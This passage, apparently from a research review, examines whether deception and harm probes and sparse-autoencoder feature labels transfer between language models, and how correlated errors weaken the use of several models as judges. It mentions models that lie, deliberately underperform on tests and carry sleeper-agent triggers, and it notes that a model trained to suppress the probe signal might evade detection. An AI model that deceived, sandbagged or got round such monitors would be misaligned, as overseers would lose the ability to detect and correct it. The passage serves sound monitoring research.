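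Nyoma had asked for all the lies, directly or as part of a game. A model that lies to serve its own goal might be in quite a different state, and probes often fail when the situation changes in this way, even if the model stays the same. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), Yoo and Skapars found that ordinary deception probes in a single Llama model did worse on new kinds of deception because they gave much weight to surface features of their training data. They then limited a probe to directions that seemed to express deception more abstractly. This closed 78 per cent of the gap to a probe trained on the new data when the model was reporting on insider trading, but only 25 per cent when it was deliberately underperforming on a test.

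### Successors of the same base model

Transfer is much easier when two models have a common origin. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models. He then applied them unchanged to the developer's chat version of each base model and to a version fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning. He didn't need a map between the models, because fine-tuning leaves the layout of neurons mostly intact.

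The direction that separates safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.03 on the original set of requests and 0.05 on an independent one. A moderate rotation does limited damage because, if nothing else changes, a probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the two classes, which is 0.82 even at 35 degrees. This similarity is a homology, so it is weak evidence about separately trained models. Tsatsos also cites an earlier study of "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they encounter a trigger. In that study, directions that exposed one such model worked on others with the same base model but not on those with a different one.

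Part of what transferred so well was the probes' tendency to mistake alarming language for harm. They flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On the independent set, a classifier that used only the text of the request had an AUC within 0.03 of one probe's, but 0.20 below another's. A probe that responds to alarming language may transfer perfectly to every model that represents such language, and that success would not be evidence that it detects harm.

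### Labels for features

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders also need to describe thousands of features, usually with a language model's help. They would save much of this work if a description written for one model also fitted others. Ognev and colleagues tested this with the single dictionary they had fitted to four base models. They scored each description by how clearly it distinguished texts that activate the feature from other texts, with 1 as the best score. When each feature had one description for all four models, the descriptions that scored at least 0.9 in one model averaged 0.85 across all four.

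Only 17 per cent of features had a shared description that good in any model. When Ognev and colleagues wrote a separate description from each model's activations, 30 per cent of features had at least one that good, which still leaves most of the dictionary without a dependable label. The labels are also a better guide to when a feature is active than to what it does. Measures of a feature's effect on the output correlated at only about 0.48 between models. A feature labelled "legal language" may therefore respond to the same passages in two models but have different effects on what each writes next.

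To add a model that was not used to build the dictionary, Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only the new model's maps into and out of it. Reconstruction was nearly as accurate as with a dictionary made for the new model alone, and the six features they checked in detail responded to the same contexts as before. Reusing the dictionary is more practical than starting again, but the experiment tests only whether old labels fit the new model. The frozen dictionary would have no entry for a concept that first appears in the new model.

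### From a working tool to a safety guarantee

A developer might reason that a deception probe works in one model, that other models share the relevant structure, and that the probe will therefore keep them safe too. The experiments support a weaker conclusion. Let $e(x)$ be the error that the reverse map makes on input $x$:

$$e(x)=h_A(x)-M_{B\to A}h_B(x)-b_{B\to A}.$$

The transferred probe's score then differs from the original probe's score by $w^\top e(x)$, apart from the constant. Fitting the map keeps $e(x)$ small on average on neutral text, but a guarantee would need a limit on $w^\top e(x)$ for every input in its scope, which the fit doesn't provide.

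A probe trained on model $A$ can fail on model $B$ even if the map from $B$'s activations to $A$'s is perfect. Suppose both models read the same question, and $B$ is about to lie while $A$ is about to answer honestly. The map would recover $A$'s honest activations from $B$'s, and the probe would report honesty. The probe therefore has to be tested on whether it predicts $B$'s own behaviour. Bakker and Louizos ran this test and found both good transfer and complete failures. They could not have foreseen the failure on GPT-OSS without labels from GPT-OSS, so a developer who relied on the average result could have installed a useless monitor without noticing.

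The average is even less reassuring when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model gives a million replies, of which 1,000 are deceptive, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of honest replies. It would raise about 100,800 alarms, fewer than one in a hundred of them correct, and miss 100 deceptive replies. The developer could reduce the false alarms only by raising the threshold, which would miss more deception. Bakker and Louizos found that transferred probes lost more performance at a 10 per cent false-alarm rate than AUC suggested.

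A guarantee also has to cover inputs and models that have been optimised against the monitor. Agreement on ordinary inputs is little evidence about these cases, as adversarial images show. When Nyoma told models to make their lies look natural, another measure of deception, based on how many directions the activations occupy, still detected the lies. But asking a model to hide its lies is only a weak search for ways to evade detection. Nyoma acknowledges that it is an open question whether a model trained to suppress the signal could escape detection.

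Fitting a map between two models requires activations from both, and the anchor method requires them from at least the target model, so outsiders can use neither method on a model whose developer offers only text output. Researchers also have to choose in advance which concepts to transfer. They have transferred directions for truthfulness, sentiment, harmful requests and instructed lies because they already knew how to label examples of these. If a more capable model deceives people in a way that has no counterpart in the older model, researchers have no direction to transfer.

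The best reply is that safety work rarely offers guarantees and that partial transfer is still useful. It can replace much of the labelled data. The mathematics probes needed 2,000 labelled solutions for training, but checking a transferred probe takes far fewer. With 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, the standard error of the AUC would be about 0.05, small enough to distinguish the failure on GPT-OSS from the success elsewhere. Transfer also saves computation. Chen and colleagues initialised a larger model's sparse autoencoder with one translated from a smaller model, and reached the same accuracy with 30 to 50 per cent less computation. A developer can also run an older model's probe on a new model as soon as the new model is ready, before anybody has labelled its replies.

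This argument is convincing as long as the developer treats the transferred tool as a first check. It is less convincing for rare behaviour, since a sample of 100 ordinary replies might contain no deception. The developer then has to provoke the behaviour, and the test is less reliable the more the provoked behaviour differs from the kind that occurs naturally.

### When models share their mistakes

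Convergence also has a cost. If models form similar concepts from similar data, they may form similar misconceptions, and a second model is then a poor check on the first. Suppose the errors of $n$ models have the same variance and every pair has correlation $\rho$. Averaging their answers reduces random error only as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent answers would. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this for 15 models on rough numerical estimates, of the kind that ask how many piano tuners work in a city. Errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike in their errors than models from different families.

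Larger models' forecasting errors are even more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models count as about 1.2 independent ones. The comparison with people is rough, since the human range comes from other research. Some correlation is also unavoidable in forecasting, because forecasts all miss in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

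Multiple-choice questions allow a more direct test because they show whether two models choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but agreement between models did not indicate which one.

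Some wrong options are tempting enough that unrelated test-takers would choose them too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with the level expected from how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. This correction is sensible, but it would also hide the effect of any misconception that all the models had learned from the same web pages. Separating the effect of tempting options from that of shared training text would require a comparison with people who had not read those pages. The evidence on confident mistakes is weaker. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some high-confidence errors on hard science questions, but it had only 46 questions.

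Shared errors matter for alignment because developers increasingly use language models to grade and supervise other language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two replies is better. Judges from different providers made errors that were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider, so using a second judge from another company did not provide an independent opinion. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Goel and others in which models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Before counting several models' approval as separate evidence, a developer would have to measure how often the models are wrong together, using cases where the right answer does not come from a language model.
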